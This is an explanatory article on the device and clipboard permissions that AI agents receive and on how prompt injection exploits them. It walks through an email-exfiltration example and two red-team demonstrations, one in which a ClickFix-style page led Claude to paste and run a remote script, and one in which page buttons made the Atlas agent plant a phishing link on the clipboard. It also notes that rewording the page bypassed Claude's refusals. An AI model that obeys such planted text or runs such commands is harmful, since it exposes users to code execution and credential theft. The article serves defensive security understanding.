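# Clipboard and device access for AI tools: what users grant, how it has been abused, and how it can be limited

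## What an AI tool can reach on a device, and who lets it in

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude started out as chat windows. The user typed or pasted something in, the model answered, and nothing else on the computer changed. Many of these products now also run as AI agents, which carry out steps themselves, such as clicking, opening files or running commands. An agent gets access to the device through permissions, which let software use a resource. The operating system, browser or agent program records and enforces these permissions.

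An AI assistant needs several permissions even for small errands. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* gives the example of booking a restaurant table and inviting the book club, which requires access to a messaging or email app, the calendar, the contact list and the phone's current location. An ordinary app asks for one or two of these for a narrow purpose, such as location for navigation. Each added permission makes an assistant more useful, so its developer has a reason to ask for all of them and, as Privacy International argues, to make the requests as quick and forgettable as possible.

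### What each kind of access exposes

| Resource | What a tool with access can see or do |
| :- | :- |
| Clipboard (the shared store that holds what the user last copied) | Read passwords, addresses or private text that the user copied for some other purpose; with write access, choose what the next paste inserts |
| Files | Read or change documents, photos and downloads, and the keys and settings that other programs keep on disk |
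| Messages and mail | Read years of correspondence, other people's half included, along with login codes and password-reset links; with sending rights, write in the user's name |
| Screen contents | See whatever is visible, from notifications to an open bank statement |
| Microphone | Hear conversations in the room, including those of people who never agreed to it |
| Location | Learn where the user is and, over time, where the user lives and works |
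| Mouse and keyboard control | Do nearly anything the user could do by hand in the open apps |
| Command line | Run programs directly, and through them reach files, the network and other software |
| Signed-in browser sessions | Act inside mail, shopping, banking and work accounts without needing a password |

The rows of the table overlap, and access to one can undo the protection on another. End-to-end encryption protects a Signal message in transit between phones, but Signal has to show the message on the screen, and Privacy International points out that an attacker who can capture the screen can read it there. Screen access can also allow more than the feature it is granted for. For ChatGPT's Mac app to take a still picture of a window, OpenAI tells users to let the app record the computer's screen and audio.

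Signed-in sessions deserve particular care. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says ChatGPT can work in the user's regular Chrome browser, on sites where the user has already logged in. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, warns that sites may treat the agent's approved clicks and form submissions as the account holder's own. The guide also says Codex can interact with the clipboard in an app it operates.

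### Three places where someone decides

The operating system is the first control on what an AI tool can reach. Macs use a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), Apple introduced its current form in 2018, and it applies a set of rules to each app separately. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) lists what TCC protects: the camera and microphone, location, photos, contacts, calendars and reminders, files in the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, and data belonging to other apps.

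Two Mac permissions cut across that list. Full Disk Access opens nearly all of a user's stored data to an app, mail and messages included. The accessibility permission, which Apple made for assistive software, lets an app read the screen and operate other apps. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* gives the reason for requiring consent to it: accessibility and automation could otherwise serve to get round the other protections. (An app that can press the buttons in a mail program hardly needs permission to open the mail files.)

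The user makes the second decision in the AI tool's own settings, by switching on features and adding connectors, which are links to other apps or accounts such as Messages or Gmail. These settings can look more powerful than they are. ChatGPT lets users choose whether it must always ask or may read without asking, but OpenAI notes that the choice does not change access in the source system. Choosing the cautious setting therefore does not reduce what the underlying link can access.

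The third comes during the task, when the agent stops and asks.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, goes through all three when it acts as a computer-use agent, operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* sets out the order. The feature is off until the user enables it for a project. On first use, macOS asks for the accessibility permission, which lets Claude click and type, and for Screen Recording, which lets it see the screen. The first time Claude needs a particular app in a session, a prompt names the app and any extras, such as clipboard access. Some apps carry a warning: a terminal is labelled "Equivalent to shell access", and Finder, the Mac's file browser, is flagged as able to read or write any file.

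The approval for individual apps ends with the session, while the project setting stays on and the macOS grants stay in place until someone removes them. In later sessions, the user therefore sees only the prompt about individual apps.

The more important difference is who enforces them. macOS enforces its own permissions from outside the agent program, while the agent program enforces its own settings and approvals, and macOS has no record of those. OpenAI describes the same split for Codex, where the macOS permissions let it see and operate apps and a separate approval determines which apps. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, the tool for controlling the computer needs both kinds of permission, and the documentation describes an error message that lists the missing macOS permissions beside the missing OpenClaw one. If the agent's own check fails, only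 the macOS permissions remain, and they were never limited to one app.

A permission check has limits even when it works. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of a link in an email app that opens in Chrome, even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

Users can also switch off the third decision. Claude's browser extension has a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Anthropic says the extension's actions aren't checked automatically either. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, distinguishes two controls. A sandbox enforces limits on which files and network resources the agent can reach, while approvals determine when it pauses to ask. Letting an automatic reviewer handle approvals doesn't change the sandbox's limits. Choosing full access lets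 the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without asking.

### Why a program starts with most of the user's rights

Desktop operating systems developed more protection between users than between a user and their own programs. A program runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. According to the technical publisher Packt, a Mac app without a sandbox has the same access rights as the user running it, so an attacker who takes over the app gets those rights too. TCC, the macOS permission system, restricts access to the resources it lists, but such an app can still reach anything else the user can, without a prompt. Phones instead put each app in its own sandbox, and permissions add to what it can reach.

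Macs have app sandboxes too, and Apple requires them for anything in its App Store. A sandboxed app gets a private folder and no unrestricted access to the rest of the user's home folder. According to Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*, it also may not use the accessibility functions for assistive apps or send automation commands to arbitrary other apps. A computer-use agent depends on that kind of control, and it is hard to see how one could work under those rules, so it runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic says there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications.

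Agents that run from the command line get their permissions less visibly. A command-line tool has no window to ask for consent in, so macOS applies the permissions of the app that started it, such as Terminal, the Mac's built-in command window. That is why many people give Terminal Full Disk Access, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025). If someone did so years ago for a backup script and now starts an AI agent from Terminal, the agent gets Full Disk Access too, and macOS need not show a new prompt. Consistent with this, Anthropic advises Claude Code users to check that their terminal app is on the Screen Recording list if the prompt for that permission keeps coming back.

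Users also grant broader access out of habit. When an app has trouble reaching a protected folder, the simplest fix is usually to give it Full Disk Access. The Eclectic Light Company warns that this can leave many apps with access they do not need.

### How prompt injection works

This access is more worrying because agents may do things their users didn't ask for. The main reason is prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text planted in a page, email or file as if its user had written it.

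The weakness follows from how agents run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenClaw and similar agents. The agent program starts a list of messages with the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and relevant memories, then adds the user's request. The model reads the list and produces the next step. If that step is a tool call, such as fetching a web page or opening a file, the program carries it out and adds the result to the same list. The model then reads the longer list, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the program reaches its limit.

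A user might ask an agent to summarize today's email. The agent fetches the messages, including one from a stranger that tells the assistant to send a certain document to a certain address. That instruction is now in the same list as the user's request. If the model treats it as an order, it outputs one tool call to open the document and another to send it. The stranger doesn't need to break into the computer. The program executes both calls because both tools are available and the user granted access to files and mail, perhaps a month earlier for sorting invoices.

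*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack to explain why a language model can't simply tell data from instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a badly built website runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by passing the field to the database in a way that never lets it count as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which text is data and which is instruction.

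Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to favour its real instructions, marking outside text as such, or scanning for attacks. David C thinks these measures are worth taking but doesn't expect them to solve the problem completely, and is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) add in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a guard that is right 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to find and exploit.

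A further difficulty is that people often want agents to act on what they read. An agent summarising a software bug report may find that it depends on a second report and rightly read that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents keep poor track of an instruction's source. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

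### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer security calls this kind of problem a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so its operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

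The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would write debugging output only through a token supplied by the user, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

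An AI agent that reads a stranger's email is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the user's authority while handling the stranger's text. David C considers the agent a worse case, because engineers could repair the compiler, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The resulting advice is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to ask what an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. Ordinary software outside the model should then enforce the limits. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading strangers' email would then have no access to private files, which is safe but rules out much of what people buy agents for.

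Such rules are based on the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This limits the damage from mistakes, though it does not prevent them, and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. They also wrote that protection should match the user's own mental picture of it, because people who have to translate their wishes into a very different language will make errors.

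Least privilege is easy to specify for a program with a fixed job. An Android developer knows what the app does and can declare its permissions in advance, but an agent's job isn't known until the user types a request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, but no other access to GitLab or the browser. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. Task-scoped permissions, which each cover a single task and end with it, would fit both requests. They are difficult to grant correctly because some component has to infer them from a vague sentence, and by the second request the agent's context already contains text from strangers.

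### Three sources of harm

Besides planted instructions, which get most of the attention, an AI tool can harm its user in two other ways, and the remedies differ. One is through ordinary software flaws. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and by May 2026 Pirch and colleagues had counted more than 100 entries for it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. Developers can patch these flaws, but nobody can yet fix prompt injection as a whole.

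A flaw can also disable a safeguard without an attacker. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search, draft and send messages through Apple's Messages app. MacRumors (2026) reported that, by default, the user must approve each message before it is sent. But OpenAI has acknowledged that certain tasks can disable the approval prompt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*.

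The other source of harm is access wider than the user understood, which can occur even when the software works exactly as designed. AppleInsider's *Apple moves to protect private Mac data from overreaching AI apps* (2026) describes AI apps that can access far more data than their users mean to share. *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026) reports that Apple strongly advises against giving AI agents full disk access. The Messages plugin requires that permission, along with the accessibility permission and the right to automate other apps. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that enabling the plugin does not by itself make ChatGPT start reading conversations. That addresses the default behavior, but the permissions remain just as broad, and they also affect people who had no part in granting them. Walsh, interviewed by Fortune about the plugin, said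 that everyone on the other end of an iMessage conversation "will never know that I have a third party inside that application".

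## How clipboard reading came to need permission

For most of its history, the clipboard had no protection. Phone makers began to restrict access to it only in 2019, and the Mac still has no general restriction. Attempts to limit access since then show, on a small scale, how permission prompts work and how they fail.

### Why every app could read it

The clipboard carries data between separate apps. When the user copies something, the first app writes it to a shared store, and when the user pastes, the second app requests the contents from the operating system. On a traditional desktop system, that request looks the same whether the user pressed the paste shortcut or the app made it unprompted. For this reason, Miguel Arroz, a former Apple employee quoted in *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* (2025), on Michael Tsai's blog, calls a restriction on clipboard reading "incredibly hard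 to get right". Arroz had proposed one inside Apple after noticing that Facebook's iPhone app checked the clipboard whenever the user switched to it and offered to post any web address it found there.

A lot of sensitive material passes through the clipboard. Sophos' *iOS 14 flags TikTok, 53 other apps spying on iPhone clipboards* mentions passwords copied from a password manager, bank account information and Bitcoin addresses. People also copy one-time login codes and pieces of private messages. The last item copied normally stays until something replaces it, so an app opened an hour later can still read a password meant for another app. Apple's *UIPasteboard*, the developer reference for the iPhone clipboard, explains that the contents transfer automatically to nearby devices on the same iCloud account, so an iPhone app could read text that the user had copied on a Mac.

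### The iPhone: first a notice, then a prompt

In March 2020 the researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk published *Popular iPhone and iPad Apps Snooping on the Pasteboard* (Mysk, 2020), which listed apps that read the clipboard's text every time they were opened. The researchers connected iPhones and iPads to Xcode, Apple's developer tool, and watched the system log, which recorded each clipboard request, the app that made it and the type of data it loaded. The list included TikTok, news apps such as those of Fox News and *The New York Times*, and games that had no feature for handling text. iOS 13.3, the iPhone system at the time, let apps read the clipboard without permission.

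The two researchers picked popular apps from several categories, so we can't use their list to estimate what share of all apps did this. The list also leaves out apps that read the clipboard only at launch or only after a later event, such as signing up. The log showed that an app had read the text, but not what the app did with it. Sophos writes that such data is typically used for advertising and tracking, whereas Mysk says the purpose was unclear.

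Apple first responded with a notice in iOS 14, released in 2020. The system tells the user when an app takes clipboard content without "user intent" and that content came from another app. Apple infers intent from actions such as tapping a system paste control or pressing Command-V. An app can still check whether the clipboard holds a web address, a number or something like a search term without triggering the notice, as long as it doesn't take the content itself.

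The notice didn't stop apps from reading the clipboard, but it let users see when they did. *iPhone Apps Stealing Clipboard Data* (Schneier on Security, 2020) reports that people testing the early version of iOS 14 quickly saw how many apps read the clipboard and how often. A video of the warnings drew more than 87,000 views within a week. TikTok had promised months earlier to stop, but the notice showed that it was still reading the clipboard. When Haj Bakry and Mysk retested the apps on their list that summer, they removed a number that no longer read the clipboard. Press coverage and the notice came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which did more to change the apps' behavior.

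Since iOS 16, released in 2022, Apple's system has asked the user whether one named app may paste from another, and the app gets the contents only if the user agrees. Apps can avoid the question by using a special paste button, which Apple's *UIPasteControl* documentation describes as a way "to paste without a user prompt". Tapping the button grants permission for one paste with no extra step, and few other permissions fit the task so closely.

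Some users saw the paste prompt far too often, and Apple issued a fix within weeks. MacRumors' *iOS 16.1 Introduces New Copy-and-Paste Permission Settings on Per-App Basis* (2022) describes the next change, a setting for each app with three choices: ask every time, deny, or allow without asking again. The setting appears only for apps that have already asked. Tapping "Allow Paste" in the prompt gives permission for that one occasion, while choosing "Allow" in Settings gives permission until the user changes it. In *Any way to remove the persistent "Allow Paste" pop up*, a developer asked on Apple's forum how to stop the repeated prompts after a user had agreed, and learned that an app cannot do this itself.

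### Android: a limit by position and by time

Google instead began by requiring most apps to be in the foreground to read the clipboard, with Android 10 in 2019. Google's *Secure Clipboard Handling* says background apps could previously read what the user had copied in the app on screen. HotHardware's *Automation Apps Are Broken By Android 13's Privacy Push* notes exceptions for the system component Android System Intelligence and for apps signed with the platform's certificate.

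Android 12 (2021) added a brief on-screen message that tells the user when an app reads the clipboard but doesn't ask for permission. Android 13 (2022) began clearing the clipboard automatically, after about an hour according to 9to5Google's *Android 13 will automatically clear your clipboard after about an hour* (2022). This helps protect a password left on the clipboard, though an app that the user opens within the hour can still read it.

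Android 13 also shows a preview of copied content, and Google tells developers to flag passwords and card numbers so that the preview hides them. The app that does the copying has to set the flag, and the flag doesn't stop another app in the foreground from reading the text.

Until Android 13, apps could also get around the foreground rule by reading the clipboard indirectly, through a different permission that didn't mention the clipboard. Some developers did this so their apps could notice every change to the clipboard, for instance to sync it between devices. Android 13 changed that permission, which broke the automation apps that relied on it.

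### Web pages: separate rules for reading and writing

The problem is harder for browsers, because people open pages from strangers all day. The Clipboard API, a web standard, lets a page read and write the system clipboard. *Clipboard API*, a reference page for web developers, says that the user must have interacted with the page recently before it can read the clipboard, and that the browser should ask for confirmation if a paste control triggered the read. To write to the clipboard, the page should have write permission under the standard, and a browser may also require a recent interaction.

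Browsers differ in how they control clipboard reading, and their rules have changed. In January 2024 Hamish Willee, who was updating that documentation, called the situation "confusing". Willee (2024) understood the consensus to be that a recent user action should control reading, instead of a stored read permission. Chen (2024) explained in *Intent to ship* that a page in Firefox can read the clipboard only after such an action. If the clipboard's contents came from a different site or from outside the browser, Firefox also shows a small paste menu that the user has to click. Other browsers may show a permission prompt the first time a page tries to read the clipboard. According to SitePoint, the page must also use an encrypted connection and be in the active tab.

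Writing to the clipboard is less restricted than reading it. According to a discussion in Mozilla's bug tracker, a page in Firefox can write without permission after a recent user action. A browser extension with the clipboard-writing permission can write at any time.

A page can also detect that the system clipboard has changed without reading its contents. W3C's *Clipboard API and events* defines a signal for this. The browser sends it only to pages that have read permission or that the user has interacted with at least once.

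### The Mac's unfinished alert

In April 2025 Apple told Mac developers to prepare for an alert like the iPhone's. According to Apple's *AppKit updates*, macOS would warn users when an app read the general clipboard, unless the read resulted from the user's input on an interface element that the system considers paste-related. Developers could turn on a preview in macOS 15.4. The Eclectic Light Company's *What has Apple added in advance of macOS 16?* (2025) expected users to get a setting with four options: always allow, always deny except for deliberate pastes, ask, or a default that asks only when the app rather than the user starts the read. It also expected that Apple would have to simplify the setting.

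Developers who tried the preview reported their results on Michael Tsai's blog. Cesare Forelli, whose app displays the current clipboard in the menu bar, found that the alert appeared every time the clipboard changed. The alert's "Allow" button granted access only once, while "Allow" in System Settings granted it permanently. Jeff Johnson stopped Link Unshortener from automatically filling in a copied web address, so that new users wouldn't see a permission request the first time they opened the app.

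Replying to a developer's complaint, Apple said it kept the permanent option out of the alert because a direct link to it would let apps wear users down with repeated dialogs until they granted permanent access. This is permission fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread because there are too many. Leaving out the link doesn't remove the problem, since a user who can't find the permanent setting keeps getting the dialogs.

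The alert never became a standard part of macOS 26, released in September 2025. In March 2026 the developer Guilherme Rambo, also quoted on the blog, found that the preview moved each app's main menu into a separate system process, presumably so that macOS could detect whether the user had chosen Paste. This broke some menu icons, and Rambo guessed that it was partly why the feature was still a preview. Another developer had seen menus become very slow.

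Apple released macOS 27.2.1 on November 9, 2026, according to MacRumors (2026), and nothing indicates that the alert came with it. Apple still calls the alert "upcoming" in its list of changes for developers, which has entries up to June 2026. A reader of Tsai's blog reports that the notes for the second test version of macOS 27.2 list the preview switch as retired. Another reader found no prompts and no clipboard setting, but was using a Mac with some system protections turned off. macOS in late 2026 therefore probably lets any app read the clipboard without asking.

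This also applies to sandboxed apps. In *Sandbox Permissions for Clipboard Monitoring and Modification in a macOS App*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked whether a sandboxed app can continuously read and change the clipboard and which declared rights it needs. The answer to the first question was "Sure", and the answer to the second was "None".

### Writing usually needs only a click

| System | Reading | Writing | What the user sees |
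| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| iPhone and iPad, iOS 16 and later | Free after a deliberate paste; otherwise the app needs approval | No permission | A prompt before other reads; nothing for a write |
| Android 13 and later | Only the app in the foreground, with system exceptions | No permission | A short message for a read; a preview of copied content |
| macOS, late 2026 | Any app | Any app | Nothing for either; a warning before some pastes into Terminal |
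| Windows | Traditionally any desktop program | Traditionally any desktop program | Nothing for either |
| Web pages | A recent user action, often followed by a prompt or paste menu | A recent user action in Firefox; some browsers also check a permission | A prompt or menu for many reads; usually nothing for a write |

Windows has traditionally treated desktop programs much as the Mac does. It also has an optional clipboard history, which can keep an item available after the user copies something else.

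The two middle columns differ because an app that reads the clipboard may obtain a secret, whereas an app that writes to it seems only to offer the user something. Many websites have a button that copies a link or a discount code, and a permission prompt for each one would be tiresome. The iPhone complaints of 2020 were also about apps reading the clipboard, which is what Apple set out to fix.

A page that can write to the clipboard can change what the user pastes next. If it replaces a copied wallet address with another one, the user may send money to a stranger. SitePoint warns that a page could also swap copied text for a dangerous command. The damage happens later, in another app, when the user pastes the text believing it is what they copied. Requiring a click before a page can write is weak protection, because people constantly click on pages for other reasons. In demonstrations involving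 OpenAI's Atlas browser and Claude, an AI agent supplied the click instead of a person.

Since version 26.4, macOS can also warn users when they paste text into Terminal, according to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*. Apple designed the warning to counter scams that persuade people to paste in malicious commands. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explains that users can choose "Paste Anyway" if they trust the source, and that macOS separately blocks commands in which it detects known malware.

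The warning appears only under narrow conditions. According to reports gathered on Michael Tsai's blog (2026), macOS checks the app the text came from against a list of 74 apps. Jeff Johnson found that the warning doesn't appear if the user has opened Terminal in the past 30 days or has Apple's developer tools installed. The blogger Dr. Drang got no warning after pasting a command into Terminal that downloaded and ran a script. People who run coding agents from Terminal are likely to meet both of Johnson's conditions, so they are the least likely to see the warning.

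### What the rules do for AI tools

When a user grants Claude Code clipboard access along with an app, the approval is broader than an iPhone's paste prompt, which covers one paste and names the app the text came from. The user can approve several apps at once, and the approval lasts for the session, so it also covers things the user hasn't copied yet. This matters more in Anthropic's desktop app, where on recent versions of macOS Claude works in background windows while the user does other things. The user and the agent share the Mac's general clipboard, so unless the agent program keeps a separate one, the agent can read a password that the user copies during the task.

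Other tools include clipboard access in a broader approval. OpenAI's Codex can use the clipboard in an app it operates, so a user who approves the app may also be approving clipboard use. Anthropic's browser extension for Claude handles approvals by action. In manual mode, it pauses before each action; in automatic mode, it reviews actions for safety and asks the user when needed. Neither tool's approvals are specific to the clipboard. A user who approves a click on a web page may not know that the page will use the click to write to the clipboard.

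iOS treats an AI app like any other app and withholds clipboard text until the user pastes it or agrees to let the app read it. Android requires an AI app to be in the foreground to read the clipboard, but an assistant with the accessibility permission can read much of what is on the screen without using the clipboard.

When an AI agent on a Mac prompts the user for permission to read the clipboard, macOS does not require permission itself. If Claude Code's clipboard check failed, macOS would let it read the clipboard, as it would any other program. By contrast, OpenClaw can take a photo only if its own camera switch is on and the user has separately granted it camera access in macOS.

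Claude Code uses screen control only when more precise tools, such as running a command, won't do. Even if the user denies clipboard access in the prompt for screen control, a program started by a command may still be able to read the clipboard, because macOS doesn't require permission for this. Whether it can depends on the limits that the agent program sets for its commands, including any sandbox.

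Limiting clipboard access still helps when an agent can see the screen, because a password manager can copy a password without displaying it. The agent gains little, however, by reading a paragraph copied from a document it can already see.

The iPhone's paste button and Firefox's paste menu, the best parts of the newer rules, are based on the idea that a deliberate action shows what the user wants. But a computer-use agent performs those actions itself. Apple planned a Mac alert that would not appear after input on a paste-related control, and the published description doesn't distinguish between a person's input and an agent's. Even if Apple had shipped the alert, an agent that chose Paste from a menu might never have triggered it.

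## Two demonstrations in which a web page filled the clipboard through an AI agent

A web page can usually write to the clipboard after one click, but an attack also needs someone to paste the text. In a widespread fraud called ClickFix, the victim both clicks and pastes. In 2025, two testers showed that an AI agent could click instead, and in one of the tests Claude also pasted the text.

### ClickFix, a fraud aimed at people

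A ClickFix page claims that something is broken or needs checking. Microsoft lists the usual pretexts as a verification step, a software update, a download error or a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots). When the visitor clicks a button, the page copies a command to the clipboard, then tells the visitor to open a terminal or a similar command window, paste the command and press Return. Because the visitor runs the command by hand, the attack can avoid some of the checks that macOS applies to downloaded apps.

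Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* explains that attackers often insert the fake check into a legitimate website they have hacked, so it may appear on a site the visitor has good reason to trust.

Older scams used a similar trick. *Attack Techniques*, a post on text/plain, the personal blog of a Microsoft Defender employee, describes a wave of scams thirteen years earlier in which people pasted script into their browser's address bar. The script took over their Facebook accounts and spread to their friends.

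ClickFix is now one of the most common ways to break into a computer or network. In a 2026 quarterly study covered by SecurityBrief UK, it made up 14.9% of initial access activity, meaning the steps intruders used to first get in. The security company ReliaQuest ranked it first for initial access in the second quarter of 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *ClickFix spear-phishing technique tops Q2 malware charts* (2026). These figures cover the incidents researchers examined, so they are better evidence of ClickFix's rank than of its share of all attacks. Microsoft's 2025 report on digital threats also ranked it first, according to SC Media, and the next edition (Microsoft, 2026) still lists this kind of deception among the heavily used ways to break in.

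Microsoft confirmed more than 250 web domains in a single campaign against Mac users. The campaign installed programs that steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Claude pasted the command itself

On May 15, 2025, at a workshop in San Francisco, the researcher behind Embrace The Red presented a version of ClickFix aimed at computer-use agents. The agent in the recorded test ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could operate a terminal program that the researcher had installed. The researcher also supplied the web page, most of which ChatGPT had written.

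The page closely followed the real fraud. When Claude clicked its button, a script copied a command to the clipboard. The page then displayed instructions and a picture of the terminal's icon so that Claude could find it on the screen. Claude opened the terminal, pasted the command and pressed Return. The command fetched a script from the researcher's website and ran it, so whoever controlled that website could run code on the computer.

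A browser normally prevents a web page from starting programs on the visitor's machine. In this test, the command left the browser through the clipboard, and Claude did everything required outside the browser with ordinary clicks and keystrokes.

Claude rarely refused, although Embrace The Red gives no count of attempts. It sometimes stopped at early versions of the page, and the researcher suspected that it had recognised a check meant for humans, which it was trained to hand over to the user. After small changes to the page's wording, the refusals almost disappeared. If the researcher was right, Claude had been reacting more to how the page looked than to the danger of running a stranger's command.

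The researcher built several variations and found that nearly all worked. In one, the page displayed the command openly and asked Claude to type it into the terminal. That also worked well, so the attack didn't depend on hiding the command from the model.

Embrace The Red doesn't mention a response from Anthropic. It advises putting firm boundaries around computer-use agents by isolating the machine, restricting its network connections and monitoring what happens on it. People often forget that isolation has a limit, since the isolated machine may itself hold passwords, access keys or source code.

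### Atlas clicked, and the user would paste

OpenAI launched Atlas, a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in, on October 21, 2025. Its agent mode let ChatGPT click through websites for the user. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not download files, install extensions, reach other apps or the file system, or use saved passwords at launch.

The next day a tester known as Pliny the Liberator posted a video of an attack on Atlas. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025), Pliny had modified their own website so that every button replaced the contents of the clipboard with a phishing link, which leads to a fake site built to collect passwords. The agent only had to click one of the buttons while working on the site.

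The harm would come later, if the user opened a new tab, pasted what they believed was an address they had copied, and arrived at the fake site. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, adds that such a site could collect login details, including the one-time codes that many accounts require. Pliny's page only wrote to the clipboard, although Android Authority describes clipboard injection as a way to intercept copied data. To obtain a password, an attacker would still need the user to paste the link and type the password into the fake site.

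Pliny said this worked so well because the agent had "zero awareness" of the text going onto the clipboard. A browser agent works from the parts of the page it receives, such as visible text and buttons. When the agent clicks a button, the browser runs the attached script, which copies its text straight to the clipboard without adding it to the messages the model reads. To discover the link, the agent would have had to paste it somewhere or inspect the clipboard.

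Nolan groups the demonstration with prompt injection, but the page didn't have to give the model any instructions. The agent clicked a button, which browser agents do all the time, so a model that ignored every planted instruction could still have clicked it. The button would also have replaced the clipboard of a person using an ordinary browser, but that person would know which site they had just visited. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone may not know that it visited the site.

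The agent also stayed within the limits that OpenAI had announced, since it didn't open another app or access a file. But apps on a Mac share one clipboard, so text from a page in Atlas could end up in any of them.

### Which checks could have stopped them

Claude pasted the text into a terminal, where it ran as a command. With Atlas, the user pastes the text, perhaps hours after the agent has finished, and it opens a web page. A check that stops one of these attacks may therefore not stop the other.

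| Check | Claude test | Atlas demonstration | Status |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Show the agent what is on the clipboard | Probably little help | Could reveal the link | Proposal |
| Give the agent its own clipboard | No help if the agent can paste from it into a terminal | Keeps the link away from the user | In Atlas from October 28, 2025 |
| Warn when someone pastes | Helps if a person has to answer the warning | Existing warnings don't cover an ordinary link | Exists in some terminals and in browser developer tools |
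| Warn because the text came from a web page | Could help, on the same condition | Could help | Proposal, though browsers already record the source |

Showing the agent the clipboard might help against Pliny's attack, since the model could notice a link unrelated to its task. It would probably help less in the other demonstration, because in one variation Claude typed a command from the page and ran it, even though it could read the command. Showing the clipboard also puts more text from strangers in front of the model, some of which may be planted instructions, and exposes private text that the user copied for another purpose.

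OpenAI gave the agent a separate clipboard instead. Six days after Pliny's post, the release notes announced that agent tasks "now use an isolated clipboard separate from your clipboard." The change was probably a response to the demonstration, but this is unconfirmed because the entry doesn't mention it. If the separation works as described, a page can still fill the agent's clipboard, and the agent may paste that text during its task, but the user's next paste is unaffected whether or not the model detects the attack.

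A private clipboard would not have stopped the attack on Claude, because the same agent copied the command and pasted it into the terminal. The agent program would also have had to block the terminal from using that clipboard.

Warnings at the moment of pasting are fairly common. Windows Terminal shows one when the pasted text contains a line break, and Chromium and Firefox block pasting into their developer tools by default. macOS warns about pasting into Terminal under the narrow conditions already described. All of these protections are designed for a person who is pasting. text/plain points out that the Windows warning only helps users who have some idea that they might be under attack. A computer-use agent may be able to click through a warning. The agent program would have to pass the question to the user, and even that would not fully solve the problem, because Microsoft (2026) notes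 in a guide to its annual report that its testers saw approval prompts ignored.

The user in Pliny's scenario pastes into the address bar, which has a different protection. After the Facebook scams, browsers began removing the prefix that makes text pasted there run as script. This does not stop a phishing link, which has no such prefix and looks like any other web address.

A better warning could depend on where the text came from. Since 2003 Windows has attached a label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet, so that programs can handle them more cautiously. text/plain discusses a version for the clipboard. Chromium and Firefox already store the address of the source page with text that a user copies, and a program receiving a paste could read that address and ask the user before continuing. Nearly all pastes are harmless, so a warning on every paste from the web would soon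 produce permission fatigue. The warning would have to be limited to risky destinations such as a terminal.

### OpenAI's answer and the hardening of Atlas

Nolan asked OpenAI for comment, and the company pointed to a statement by Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. Willison (2025) quotes it at length in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said that OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards and built systems to detect and block attacks.

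Stuckey also described two controls for users. In logged-out mode, the agent works without access to the user's accounts. In Watch Mode, which is for sensitive sites, the agent is supposed to pause if the user leaves the tab. Willison thought logged-out mode "very smart" but could not get Watch Mode to appear on GitHub or an online banking site, where Atlas carried on after Willison switched to another application.

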